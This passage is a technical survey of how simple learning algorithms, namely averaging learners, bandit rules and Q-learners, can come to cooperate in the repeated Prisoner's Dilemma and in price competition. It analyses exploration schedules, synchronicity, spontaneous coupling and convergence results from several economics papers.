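Banchio and Mantegazza later judged the approximations of 2009 and 2010 "mutually inconsistent". When future rewards have no weight, the two sets of equations agree, up to the time scale, wherever each learner's estimate for one action is strictly highest, so in that case the disagreement probably concerns ties. Wunder and colleagues could not solve their own model exactly when both learners' estimates were tied. They expected potentially chaotic behaviour there and relied partly on simulation. Their results for the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on such periods, in which both learners keep switching between cooperation and defection.

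## Averaging learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas and colleagues show that whether two averaging learners can settle on cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how they explore. Two learners with a constant exploration rate cannot, but learners that stop exploring sometimes do, and identical learners that never randomize always do. They can cooperate even though mutual defection is the game's only resting point at any exploration rate, and even though an averaging learner takes smaller and smaller steps, so that chance rewards disturb its estimates less over time.

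Here, two learners settle on cooperation if, from some round on, both rank cooperation first in every round. A pair that does not meet this definition may still cooperate for a very long time.

### Synchronicity

The synchronicity of an action is the fraction of the times a learner takes it that the rival takes the same action. Each learner has one value for cooperating (charging the high price), ξ_H, and one for defecting (charging the low price), ξ_L. In the notation of the previous section, ξ_H is q(C) and ξ_L is 1 − q(D).

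For general β and γ, the estimates given there become

cooperation: βξ_H,

defection: γξ_L + (1 − ξ_L) = 1 − (1 − γ)ξ_L.

Cooperation ranks first when the first line exceeds the second, which means

βξ_H + (1 − γ)ξ_L > 1.

With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the two synchronicities must add up to more than 10/9, or about 1.11.

The number of rounds in which the sellers' actions matched is not enough to determine their estimates. Douglas and colleagues compare two histories of 12 rounds, each with ten matching rounds. In the first, the sellers cooperated together ten times and each defected alone once. With the running example's payoffs, each seller's estimate for cooperation is 0.82. Its estimate for defection is 1, because it defected only once, against a cooperator. In the second history, the sellers cooperated together five times, defected together five times and each defected alone once. Each seller's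 estimates are then 0.75 for cooperation and 0.25 for defection.

If the rival's actions are uncorrelated with the seller's own, the rival cooperates equally often in both kinds of round. Call that share p. Then ξ_H = p and ξ_L = 1 − p, and the left side of the condition becomes

βp + (1 − γ)(1 − p).

This is a weighted average of β and 1 − γ, which are both below 1. The average is therefore also below 1, so defection ranks first for every permitted β and γ. Negative correlation makes the sum smaller. More generally, ξ_H + ξ_L − 1 equals the covariance between the two sellers' cooperation divided by c(1 − c), where c is the share of rounds in which the seller itself cooperated. In the running game, a seller that cooperates half the time ranks cooperation first only if the covariance is above 0.25/9 ≈ 0.028.

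### Constant exploration, one greedy profile at a time

Epsilon-greedy sellers draw independently within each round, so their actions can become correlated only through changes in the greedy profile. The proof for a constant exploration rate asks what would happen if each profile lasted forever. With ε = 0.1, the estimates would tend to the values from the previous section, which apply to the four profiles as follows:

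| Greedy actions (seller 1, seller 2) | Seller 1: cooperation, defection | Seller 2: cooperation, defection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 0.855, 0.955 | 0.855, 0.955 | both come to prefer defection |
| defect, cooperate | 0.855, 0.955 | 0.045, 0.145 | seller 2 comes to prefer defection |
| cooperate, defect | 0.045, 0.145 | 0.855, 0.955 | seller 1 comes to prefer defection |
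| defect, defect | 0.045, 0.145 | 0.045, 0.145 | neither switches |

The argument depends on the exploration floor, which makes each seller play both actions infinitely often. The share of each average that comes from rewards before the profile began therefore shrinks to zero, and by the law of large numbers the averages converge to the values in the table. Three of the four profiles cannot last forever, because each includes at least one seller whose greedy action is to cooperate, and that seller would eventually rank defection first.

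The correction can take a long time. Suppose both sellers are cooperating, their estimate for cooperation is 0.855, and their estimate for defection is 0.5 after 100 defections. New defections earn 0.955 on average, so a seller needs about 355 of them to raise the estimate above 0.855. At one defection in 20 rounds, that takes about 7,100 rounds. If the estimate of 0.5 came from 1,000 defections, it would take about 71,000 rounds, because each new payoff changes the average less when the learner has more past defections.

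### What the proof leaves open

Douglas and colleagues show that no profile except mutual defection can last forever. This is enough to prove their proposition as worded, that epsilon-greedy learners with constant exploration never learn to collude. Their proof ends with a stronger conclusion, that the sellers converge to mutual defection and each cooperates with probability ε/2. That conclusion also requires showing that the sellers do not keep switching between profiles forever.

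The missing step matters because a profile can end long before the estimates reach the values in the table. Suppose two sellers have cooperated together in 550 rounds, defected together in 550, and each defected alone in 450. Both estimate 0.495 for cooperation and 0.505 for defection, so both now defect. Further defections earn only 0.145 on average, which lowers the estimate for defection, while the estimate for cooperation hardly changes because the sellers rarely cooperate. After roughly 30 rounds, cooperation has the higher estimate again and mutual defection ends, although it can last forever in other cases. The estimates may then stay close together while play keeps switching, a possibility that the next section examines for Q-learners.

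Simulations suggest that averaging learners settle on defection. Douglas and colleagues simulated two games with different payoffs, each for 10,000 rounds with ε = 0.01, and in both games both sellers ended up ranking defection first.

*An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (Bravo, 2011) proves the nearest theorem, which covers averaging learners that observe only their own rewards, in games with any number of players. The learners' estimates converge with probability 1 to a unique resting point under two main conditions. Each learner's choice probabilities must stay positive and vary smoothly with its estimates, and any change in the estimates must produce a smaller change in the expected rewards. The theorem does not cover epsilon-greedy, which fails the first condition because the probability of cooperating jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 when the estimate for cooperation overtakes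 the estimate for defection.

Softmax meets both conditions if its temperature is high enough, which in the running game means above 0.45. At a temperature of 0.5, the estimate for defection ends up exactly 0.1 above the estimate for cooperation, but each seller cooperates in about 45 per cent of rounds. The theorem therefore covers sellers whose choices depend only weakly on what they have learned. Extending it to a rule as decisive as epsilon-greedy would need a different proof.

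### A floor is not enough without convergence

Douglas and colleagues also prove a more general proposition about persistently random learners, which keep the probability of every action above a fixed positive number. If both learners' probabilities of cooperating converge, both eventually rank defection first. When the rival's probability converges to p, a learner's estimates tend to βp for cooperation and γ + (1 − γ)p for defection. The estimate for defection is higher by γ(1 − p) + (1 − β)p, which is always positive.

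This proposition assumes that the learners' probabilities of cooperating converge, which the epsilon-greedy proof does not establish. If two epsilon-greedy sellers switched profiles forever, these probabilities would keep jumping between 0.05 and 0.95.

A counterexample shows why the assumption matters. Two sellers cooperate with probability 0.99 in even rounds and 0.51 in odd rounds, so neither action ever has a probability below 0.01. Over many rounds, the rival cooperates in

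(0.99² + 0.51²) / (0.99 + 0.51) ≈ 82.7 per cent

of the rounds in which a seller cooperates, but in only

(0.01 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.51) / (0.01 + 0.49) ≈ 52.0 per cent

of those in which it defects. In the running game, the estimates tend to 0.744 for cooperation and 0.568 for defection. In any single round, defecting would still earn 0.1 more on average. Cooperation ranks first because most defections happen in odd rounds, when the rival defects more too.

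The sellers draw independently each round, and their actions are correlated only because they follow the same schedule. If one seller were a round out of step, the estimates would be 0.606 for cooperation and 0.982 for defection, and the effect would reverse. Douglas and colleagues built this rule to make a logical point, and it does not learn from its rewards. It is still consistent with the ranking it produces, since it always gives cooperation the higher probability. An exploration floor therefore ensures that a seller keeps sampling both actions, but not that it samples them under the same conditions.

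### Explore-then-commit

Without an exploration floor, a mistaken ranking of actions can become permanent. If two explore-then-commit sellers each choose uniformly at random for one round, they settle on cooperation with probability 1/4, whatever the payoffs, because both must happen to cooperate in that round. If both explore for the same larger number of rounds, they settle on cooperation only when chance correlation between their draws makes it look better to both.

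Douglas and colleagues prove that the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of exploratory rounds, t*. They also derive an approximation, exp(−t* × C), where

C = (1 − β + γ)² / (2[β² + (1 − γ)²] + (1 + β − γ)²).

In the running game, C is about 0.0062. The formula describes how fast the probability of cooperation falls but overstates the probability itself, which the underlying normal distribution approximates better. The condition for cooperation is 0.9 × (ξ_H + ξ_L) > 1. Under uniform exploration, the left side has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.9/√t*, so it must exceed its mean by √t*/9 standard deviations. With these payoffs, this value is nearly the same for both sellers, so they usually make the mistake together. The probability of cooperation is roughly 13 per cent after 100 exploratory rounds, 1.3 per cent after 400 and 0.02 per cent after 1,000.

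The simulations with 500 trials for each pair of payoffs match this pattern. Cooperation was more common after shorter exploration, with a higher β or with a lower γ.

In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), sellers explore prices independently for an initial period and then set prices using a demand model that leaves out the rival. Their prices become correlated through the later cycle of estimating and optimizing, and end up above the competitive level. This result depends on sellers that commit once and stop learning. In the paper's comparison case, sellers keep perturbing their prices independently in every period, and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium unless something else links the sellers.

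### Geometric decay

Sellers whose exploration rate is η^t, with η below 1, behave differently. Douglas and colleagues simulated 30 games of 10,000 rounds for each pair of payoffs at three decay rates. The sellers usually ended up cooperating when γ was below roughly β/4 and rarely did when it was well above that. With β = 0.9, the boundary is at about γ = 0.225, so the running game, with γ = 0.1, is well inside the cooperative region.

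In their explanation, while η^t is close to 1, both sellers choose almost at random, their actions are nearly uncorrelated, and defection ranks first. As exploration fades, they defect together more often, so ξ_L approaches 1 and the estimate for defection falls towards γ. The estimate for cooperation stays where it was because the sellers now hardly ever cooperate. Once the estimate for defection is low enough, cooperation ranks first if βξ_H > γ.

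The value of ξ_H depends on the few rounds in which a seller cooperated while exploring. If defection is the greedy action throughout, then over an infinite run a seller expects to cooperate

1/(4(1 − η²)) times together with its rival and (1 + 2η)/(4(1 − η²)) times alone.

With η = 0.99, each learner cooperates about 12.6 times with the other and 37.4 times alone, so ξ_H is about 0.25. A typical exploratory cooperation happens when the exploration rate is near one half, and a greedy defector then cooperates with probability one quarter. This gives the threshold γ < β/4. In the running game, the estimate for cooperation is about 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.23, while the estimate for defection is approaching 0.1. The full approximation, which treats ξ_H as a random quantity with a beta distribution, gives a probability of cooperation above 99 per cent.

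The calculation follows only one seller and assumes that the other's estimates are nearly the same, so it does not cover the case where one seller switches to cooperation earlier and earns 0 until the other follows. The simulations support the boundary, but Douglas and colleagues have no exact formula for the probability. Once both sellers cooperate, each new reward of 0.9 raises their estimate for cooperation, and they almost never make the exploratory defections that could reveal the reward of 1.

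Under explore-then-commit, longer uniform exploration brings both synchronicities close to 1/2, and their sum is then too low for cooperation. With slower geometric decay, however, ξ_H approaches 1/4 while ξ_L still approaches 1, and their sum of about 1.25 exceeds the 1.11 needed for cooperation in the running game.

### Exploration that fades but never ends

Both rules have finite total exploration. Douglas and colleagues treat them as greedy-in-the-limit learners, which play their greedy action with a probability that tends to 1. An exploration rate that falls as 1/n also belongs to this class, but its total exploration is infinite, so results for the other two do not apply to it.

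The argument by profiles does carry over from constant exploration, so only mutual defection can last forever. Suppose both sellers ranked cooperation first forever under such a schedule. Each would still defect infinitely often, almost always against a cooperator, so its estimate for defection would approach 1 while its estimate for cooperation approached 0.9. Defection would eventually rank first, so the profile could not last. In the two mixed profiles, the estimates of the seller that ranks cooperation first would approach 0 for cooperation and 0.1 for defection, so that seller would also come to rank defection first.

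As with a constant rate, this does not rule out endless switching. Whether two averaging learners with a 1/n schedule converge to defection is an open question, which neither Douglas and colleagues nor Bravo settles. Bravo's theorem requires choice probabilities to stay above a fixed positive number, and a vanishing exploration rate lets them fall below it. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, describe the broader question of which algorithms are prone to collusion as wide open.

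Even if convergence were proved, it might take too long to matter in practice. Suppose two sellers are cooperating, and each values defection at 0.5 after 100 defections. Raising that estimate to 0.9 takes 400 more defections against a cooperator. With an exploration rate of C/t, a seller makes about (C/2) ln(N/n) exploratory defections between rounds n and N, so reaching 400 requires N to be e^(800/C) times n. For C = 100, the game must become about 3,000 times as long. For C = 1, the factor is e^800, so the sellers would keep cooperating for any realistic length of time.

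The open case affects a wider claim by Douglas and colleagues. They argue that firms may avoid persistently random learners because a single learner with a permanent exploration floor has linear regret, and they describe greedy-in-the-limit learners as the better choice. But geometric decay and explore-then-commit with a fixed exploration period also have linear regret. Of the three greedy-in-the-limit methods, only the 1/n schedule can achieve logarithmic regret, and its behaviour in the game is still unknown.

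### Identical learners without randomness

Two sellers that use the same deterministic rule and break ties the same way choose the same first action, because both start with an empty history. They then receive the same reward, so their histories stay identical and their actions match in every later round. Neither ever observes the rewards when only one seller defects. Once they have tried both actions, their estimates are exactly 0.9 for cooperation and 0.1 for defection, and both synchronicities are 1. This holds for every β above γ and for any such rule that tries each action at least once, including explore-then-commit if both sellers take the actions in turn.

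Upper-confidence-bound sellers reach the same outcome even if they break the first tie at random. Each tries both actions in the first two rounds. If they choose different actions in the first round, they swap in the second, and each then has one reward of 0 from cooperating and one of 1 from defecting. Their records now match, so they act alike from the third round on. One more round of mutual cooperation raises the estimated reward for cooperating to 0.45, and two rounds of mutual defection lower the estimate for defecting to 0.4.

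The sellers will try cooperation again after its bad start only if the exploration bonus is large enough. In the version that Douglas and colleagues analyse, the bonus after n plays is √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where δ is a confidence parameter between 0 and 1. A smaller δ means more exploration, and cooperation is certain if δ is below e^(−γ²/2). With γ = 0.1 this limit is 0.995, so nearly every choice of δ guarantees cooperation.

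The proof relies on the sellers always acting alike, but cooperation often survives when they do not. In 73,000 simulated games of 10,000 rounds in which the sellers had unequal values of δ, 41.3 per cent ended in cooperation. In another 71,000 games, one seller was alone in the market for up to 99 rounds before the other entered, and 37.7 per cent ended in cooperation. These percentages are averages over randomly drawn payoffs and parameters, so they are not the chance of cooperation in any particular market. When δ is unequal, the chosen values determine the simulated outcome, but very small changes in them can reverse it, and Douglas and colleagues found no simple pattern.

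They conclude that banning algorithms that respond to rivals' prices would not stop these sellers from reaching high prices, because the sellers never observe those prices. Firms that buy the same learning software from one supplier may also end up with high prices, even if the supplier did not design it to produce them.

### Noise and many prices

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) proved the earliest of these results in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a pricing study. Two sellers using UCB1 with two prices and noiseless profits always match prices from the third round on, and the share of rounds with the low price tends to zero. The bonus still makes them try the low price occasionally, but always in the same rounds. With the running payoffs and a matching start, each seller defects about 2 ln t/0.8² times in t rounds, or about 43 times in the first million.

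Real profits are noisy, and the random errors give sellers different estimates. The sellers therefore stop moving in lockstep, experiment at different times, and find that the low price earns more. A seller that later returns to the high price usually does so alone and earns the worst payoff, which further lowers its estimate for that price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) observes that most theoretical work on algorithmic collusion uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with deterministic payoffs, and therefore leaves out this effect.

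Hansen and colleagues measured the effect of noise in simulations with 91 prices between 0.10 and 1.00. A seller's demand was 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price, and costs were zero. The Nash price is 0.40, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 0.80. After two million rounds, the median prices were as follows, where the noise is a uniform random error added to each seller's profit:

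| | Noise ±10 | ±2.5 | ±1 | ±0.4 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use UCB1-Tuned | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both use epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One uses UCB1-Tuned, the other copies its price | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Even the smallest noise is large compared with the true profits, which are 0.144 at the Nash price and 0.192 at the joint optimum, so high prices do not require nearly exact payoffs. In the UCB1-Tuned simulations, the two sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 3 per cent of runs at the highest noise level and 69 per cent at the lowest.

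Epsilon-greedy kept prices near the Nash price at every noise level, even with a very low exploration floor. With ε = 0.01 and 91 prices, each price has a minimum probability of about 0.00011, or about 220 random draws in two million rounds.

The paper's online appendix (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2020) explains the role of correlation using a simpler seller that fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. If the two sellers' prices always move together, sales appear to follow 0.48 − 0.3 × price, because the line combines the effects of both prices. The best price on that line is 0.80. If the prices are uncorrelated, the seller estimates the true slope of 0.9 and includes its rival's average effect in the baseline. Two such sellers settle at 0.40, the Nash price, although neither has modelled the other. Perfect correlation therefore makes customers look less sensitive to price than they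 are, and high synchronicity similarly makes defection look worse than it is.

Evidence from real markets is only suggestive. Hansen and colleagues found in price records for 830 Amazon products that the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, when demand was steadier. They inferred how steady demand was from the rate of new customer reviews. They could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and shared costs could also make prices move together.

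Douglas and colleagues simulated pricing with 100 prices between 0 and 10 and a cost of 1 per sale. Market shares followed a logit formula, so the cheaper seller got more customers but not all of them, and the Nash price was 3. They ran each algorithm 100 times for 100,000 rounds. Epsilon-greedy sellers with a constant exploration rate learned prices near 3. Geometric decay of the rate generally led to higher prices, and slightly higher ones when η was closer to 1. Explore-then-commit also led to higher prices when the exploration period was shorter. Upper-confidence-bound sellers chose the maximum price without noise, but with noise their prices were generally below those of explore-then-commit.

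The ranking of the algorithms fits the theory, but the price levels reflect an unusual market. The two sellers' shares always add up to the whole market, so high prices never reduce total sales. Joint profit therefore rises up to the maximum price, where each seller earns 4.5 per round, compared with 1 at the Nash price.

Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, tested similar algorithms under several models of demand. Epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling all converged to the Nash equilibrium. Of these bandit rules, only the upper-confidence-bound rule kept prices high, and only when all sellers used the same version. The effect was much weaker with more than three sellers, and prices quickly fell to the Nash level when sellers used different algorithms. These results agree with Douglas and colleagues' conjecture that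 more sellers and more varied algorithms reduce synchronicity.

Bichler and colleagues also prove that Exp3 converges to the Nash equilibrium, or to prices close to it, in the markets they model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Exp3 favours defection because its importance-weighted running totals estimate what each action would have earned over all rounds, and defection would always have earned more. An averaging learner instead compares its average payoff from the rounds in which it cooperated with its average payoff from the rounds in which it defected. Synchronicity measures how much the rival's behaviour differed between those two sets of rounds.

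## Q-learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in price competition

Two Q-learners with a constant exploration rate can cooperate in most rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma for a very long time, although mutual defection is the only resting point. They keep returning to cooperation after short periods of defection. Banchio and Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. It requires a constant learning rate, which lets one or two rewards reverse a learner's ranking of the two actions, and a low exploration floor, which keeps the estimated value of the unused action almost unchanged.

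### One cycle of spontaneous coupling

Suppose two sellers play the running game with a learning rate of 0.05 and, to keep the numbers simple, a discount factor of 0. Both have been cooperating. Their estimates for defection are nearly as high as those for cooperation, because their occasional exploratory defections earned 1. Seller 1 then explores and defects alone:

| | Seller 1: cooperation, defection | Seller 2: cooperation, defection |
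|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.855, 0.850 | 0.855, 0.840 |
| After seller 1 defects alone | 0.855, 0.858 | 0.812, 0.840 |
| After both defect | 0.855, 0.820 | 0.812, 0.803 |
| After both cooperate | 0.857, 0.820 | 0.817, 0.803 |

Seller 1's exploratory defection earns 1, which lifts its estimate for defection just above its estimate for cooperation. Seller 2 earns 0, so its estimate for cooperation falls by a twentieth, to below its estimate for defection. In the next round both sellers defect and earn 0.1, and their estimates for defection fall sharply. Cooperation then ranks first again for both sellers, and they return to it together.

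During the spell of defection, both sellers' estimates for cooperation are out of date. Cooperating against a defector would have earned nothing, but neither seller tried it, so both still value cooperation at what it earned when both cooperated. A greedy defector cooperates so rarely that the spell usually ends before it learns how little cooperation now earns. Later exploratory defections raise the estimate for defection again, and another cycle begins. An observer could mistake the short spells of defection for punishment, but these learners keep no record of what the other seller did.

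Banchio and Mantegazza simulated such learners in a game about a shared investment. Each player has two dollars and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and which the players then share equally. If both invest, each gets 2g. If only one does, the investor gets g and the other player 2 + g. If neither does, each keeps 2. Subtracting g from every payoff and halving the result gives the notation used so far, with

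β = g/2 and γ = 1 − g/2.

The running game, with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, is therefore the case g = 1.8.

With ε = 0.1, α = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the simulated players defected most of the time only when g was low. At higher values of g, cooperation had the higher estimate in a large share of the last 20,000 of 100,000 rounds, with irregular but recurrent spells of defection. In the last 500 rounds of one run that Banchio and Mantegazza display, with g = 1.8, cooperation usually has the higher estimate. Whenever defection overtakes it, the estimate for defection falls almost immediately.

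The same pattern appeared in a simulated market with eight actions. Two advertisers used Q-learning to decide which of three search keywords to bid on: their own brand, the rival's brand and a neutral word. Bidding on all three was a dominant strategy and would have earned each advertiser 0.3 per round on average. In 18 of 50 runs, both learned not to bid on the rival's brand, which doubled their earnings to 0.6. Here too, one advertiser would from time to time discover that the rival's keyword was profitable, and the division of the market would break down and then re-form.

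### The continuous-time model

To analyse the cycles, Banchio and Mantegazza make the learning steps ever smaller and more frequent, so that each estimate follows its expected change. If cooperation is the greedy action of both sellers in the running game, each seller's estimates obey

dQ(C)/dt = α × (1 − ε/2) × [0.9 × (1 − ε/2) + δQ(C) − Q(C)],

dQ(D)/dt = α × (ε/2) × [0.9 × (1 − ε/2) + 0.1 + δQ(C) − Q(D)].

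The factor after α is the probability that the seller plays the action, and the square brackets contain the distance from the estimate to its target. At ε = 0.1, cooperation earns 0.855 on average and defection 0.955, but the estimate for cooperation moves 19 times as fast at the same distance from its target. When both sellers' greedy action is defection, cooperation earns 0.045 on average and defection 0.145, the estimate for defection moves 19 times as fast, and δQ(D) replaces δQ(C).

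With two estimates per seller, the full system has four variables and often behaves chaotically. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore assume that both sellers start with the same estimates. The equations are deterministic, so the estimates stay equal and the sellers always have the same greedy action. This rules out the two mixed profiles.

Under this assumption, the outcome depends on a critical exploration rate,

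1 − √((2 − g)/g).

If ε is at or above the threshold, the sellers end up at mutual defection from every starting point. If ε is lower, some starting points lead to a tie, where cooperation and defection have the same estimate. The tie holds because exploratory defections raise the estimate for defection when cooperation is slightly ahead, and mutual defection quickly lowers that estimate when defection is slightly ahead. In the limit, these cycles shrink to a single point at which the sellers divide their time between the two actions.

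| g | β | γ | Critical exploration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

In the running game, cooperation becomes impossible only when each seller plays its non-greedy action in a third of all rounds. An exploration rate of 0.1 is far below that level, and in this model it prevents cooperation only if g is less than about 1.1.

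The formula also follows from synchronicity. Two sellers with the same greedy action choose the same action with probability (1 − ε/2)² + (ε/2)², which is 0.905 at ε = 0.1. The sum of their synchronicities is highest when they spend half their time on each greedy action, and each synchronicity then equals this matching probability. In the running game, the sum must reach 10/9 for cooperation to do as well as defection, so the matching probability must be at least 5/9. It equals 5/9 exactly when ε = 2/3.

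### The tie point in the running game

Let q be the common estimate at the tie and s the share of time in which cooperation is the greedy action. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, both estimates stand still if

s × 0.95 × (0.855 − q) = (1 − s) × 0.05 × (q − 0.045),

s × 0.05 × (0.955 − q) = (1 − s) × 0.95 × (q − 0.145).

The first line balances the gains and losses of the estimate for cooperation, and the second does the same for defection. The stable solution is q ≈ 0.855 and s ≈ 0.993, so cooperation is greedy about 99 per cent of the time. Each seller earns about 0.855 per round, compared with 0.14 when defection is always greedy. In the model, a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the estimates at the tie by ten but leaves s unchanged.

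Mutual defection is still possible at ε = 0.1, but only if the sellers start with pessimistic estimates. For example, if both initially value defection at 1, they reach the tie whenever their initial estimate for cooperation is above about 0.18. Banchio and Mantegazza started their simulations with estimates higher than any rewards could produce, which favours the tie.

The assumption of equal starting estimates matters more. Without it, Banchio and Mantegazza find no steady state at which both sellers are tied, and two paths that start almost identically soon diverge completely. They argue that a looser form of coupling remains, because both sellers were close to a tie more than 90 per cent of the time in the chaotic path they examined. In simulations, Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, also saw phases of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, separated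 by phases, absent from the symmetric model, in which one learner cooperated more than the other.

### The same balance for averaging learners

The proof that averaging learners never settle on cooperation does not rule out their switching between profiles forever. A calculation like Banchio and Mantegazza's shows what such switching could look like, although they do not study averaging learners.

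Suppose two averaging sellers with ε = 0.1 always rank their actions alike, and cooperation has ranked first in a share s of all rounds so far. The covariance between their cooperation is then 0.81 × s(1 − s), and the two estimates are equal when

0.81 × s(1 − s) / (0.0475 + 0.81 × s(1 − s)) = 1/9.

One solution is again s ≈ 0.993, with both estimates at about 0.855. The tie is the same for averaging learners and Q-learners because, at δ = 0, any estimate that has stopped changing must equal the average reward from the rounds in which the learner took that action.

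The balance also corrects itself. If the sellers have cooperated in more than 99.3 per cent of rounds, defection ranks first, and they defect until the share falls. If the share is slightly lower, cooperation ranks first and they cooperate. Two averaging learners that stayed in step could therefore switch forever and still cooperate almost all the time. (The equation's other solution, s ≈ 0.007, is unstable, and sellers that have cooperated less than that go on defecting.)

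This calculation does not refute the result of Douglas and colleagues, because sellers that keep switching have not settled on cooperation, and the simulations that Douglas and colleagues ran with averaging learners did end in defection. But ruling out endless switching requires an argument about how the two sellers' histories diverge. Independent exploration gives the sellers different records, and long records make it hard for them to synchronize again.

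After 10,000 rounds at the tie, for example, each seller has defected about 570 times. Suppose seller 1 switches to defection while seller 2 still values cooperation 0.01 more highly than defection. Seller 2 then needs roughly 500 rounds of losses before it switches too. Meanwhile, seller 1 receives about 450 rewards of 1, which change its estimate for defection considerably. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.05 would lower its estimate for cooperation by 0.043 in the first such round and switch at once. An averaging learner's delay grows in proportion to the length of its history. This may be why averaging learners defect in simulations where Q-learners cooperate, but nobody has proved it.

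### What survives when exploration is rare

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, keep the learning rate fixed instead of letting the learning steps become small, and follow the random updates directly. They study a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, price competition between sellers of identical goods, and some auctions. "Memoryless" means that the learners choose from their current estimates alone and cannot condition their choice on the previous round.

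They show that without exploration, play always ends in an absorbing state, which the learners never leave. In that state, both learners take the same action, their Q-value for it equals the payoff from playing it forever, and their Q-values for all other actions are lower. Any symmetric profile can persist this way, including the most collusive one. In the running game with δ = 0, two sellers whose Q-value is 0.9 for cooperation and lower for defection will cooperate forever.

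Exploration makes some absorbing states easier to leave than others. For any constant ε above zero, the learners spend a fixed share of their time in each state in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if this share stays positive as ε tends to zero. Xu and Zhao prove that only the Nash state is stochastically stable. In this state, both learners play the Nash equilibrium, and each has correct estimates for all its actions against the other's equilibrium action. In the running example, these estimates are 0.1 for defection and 0 for cooperation.

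Xu and Zhao prove this by counting the deviations needed to leave each absorbing state. From any absorbing state other than the Nash state, a single exploratory move can start a transition to another absorbing state that is closer to the Nash state in an order they construct. Leaving the Nash state takes at least two deviations in the same round. When ε is small, the probability of one deviation is proportional to ε and the probability of two simultaneous deviations is proportional to ε², so in the long run the learners are almost always in the Nash state.

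In one example of the running game, δ = 0, α = 0.05, and both sellers start with estimates of 0.9 for cooperation and 0.1 for defection. When seller 2 explores by defecting, it earns 1 and its estimate for defection rises to 0.145. Both sellers then return to cooperation, but the higher estimate remains because neither seller defects until the next exploratory move. Each further defection raises the estimate, and after 43 defections seller 2 ranks defection above cooperation. Seller 1, which has not explored, then loses a twentieth of its estimate for cooperation in every round and starts to defect after about 42 more rounds. Seller 2 switches between the two actions for a while, but it earns nothing each time it cooperates, and both sellers end up defecting.

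In the Nash state, by contrast, a seller that cooperates alone earns 0, which matches its estimate for cooperation, so that estimate doesn't change. The other seller's estimate for defection rises briefly from 0.1 to 0.145 and then returns to 0.1. Only a round in which both cooperate has a lasting effect, raising both sellers' estimates for cooperation to 0.045. Three such rounds in a row would raise them to 0.128 and start a period of cooperation. On average, both sellers explore cooperation in the same round once in 400 rounds at ε = 0.1 and once in four million at ε = 0.001.

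### Why convergence can take so long

In the path just described, only one seller explores. If both explore, their estimates for defection rise at about the same pace, they tend to switch together, and coupling brings them back to cooperation. Xu and Zhao accordingly find that exploration starts the deviations that undermine high prices but can also undo the effect of earlier ones.

The second effect is clearest when there are many prices. Once one seller undercuts the other, they keep undercutting each other until the price is so low that even the seller with all the customers earns less than it estimated. Both then jump back to higher prices and start undercutting again. The prices repeat in a cycle without the estimates returning to their earlier values, because a seller abandons a greedy price only after the estimate for that price has fallen. If nothing else happened, each cycle would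 bring the sellers closer to the Nash state.

Random exploration can raise those estimates again, because a Q-learner's target includes δ times its highest estimate even when the action just tried earned nothing. With δ = 0.9 and a highest estimate of 5, a price that attracts no customers has a target of 4.5. If the estimate for that price had fallen to 3, trying it would raise the estimate toward 4.5. A high discount factor strengthens this effect, while at δ = 0 the target would be 0 and the estimate would fall.

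Xu and Zhao therefore approximate learning by a random walk of L steps towards the Nash state. Each exploratory move takes the learners one step closer with probability p, takes them one step back with probability q, or leaves them where they are. If p and q differ, the expected number of exploratory moves from the far end is

L/(p − q) + q/(p − q)² × [(q/p)^L − 1].

When L is 50, p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the walk takes about 480 exploratory moves. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.3, it takes about 19 billion. The time grows roughly in proportion to L when progress is more likely than relapse, and exponentially in L when relapse is more likely.

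Xu and Zhao estimated these quantities from accelerated simulations with 100 prices and an exploration rate of 10⁻¹⁰. They measured time in units of 1/ε, the expected interval between deviations, so the results barely depend on ε when it is small. When both sellers explored at random, relapse was usually more likely than progress, and the convergence time grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Preventing just one seller from exploring unprofitable prices was enough to make progress more likely again. Some combinations of parameters took too long to simulate.

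They also simulated auctions with δ = 0.95 and α = 0.15 in which bidders explored only their best responses. Convergence took from about one exploratory move to more than 10,000, depending on how much of its own bid the winner had to pay. At ε = 0.001, 10,000 exploratory moves take about ten million rounds. Bidders that also explored unprofitable bids took far longer to converge.

The effect of the learning rate is less regular. A lower α makes each step smaller, so the sellers need more steps to reach the Nash state, but it also weakens the effect of unprofitable exploration. At a discount factor of δ = 0.75, lowering α first lengthened the convergence time, then shortened it sharply, and then lengthened it again. At δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, lowering α only lengthened the convergence time.

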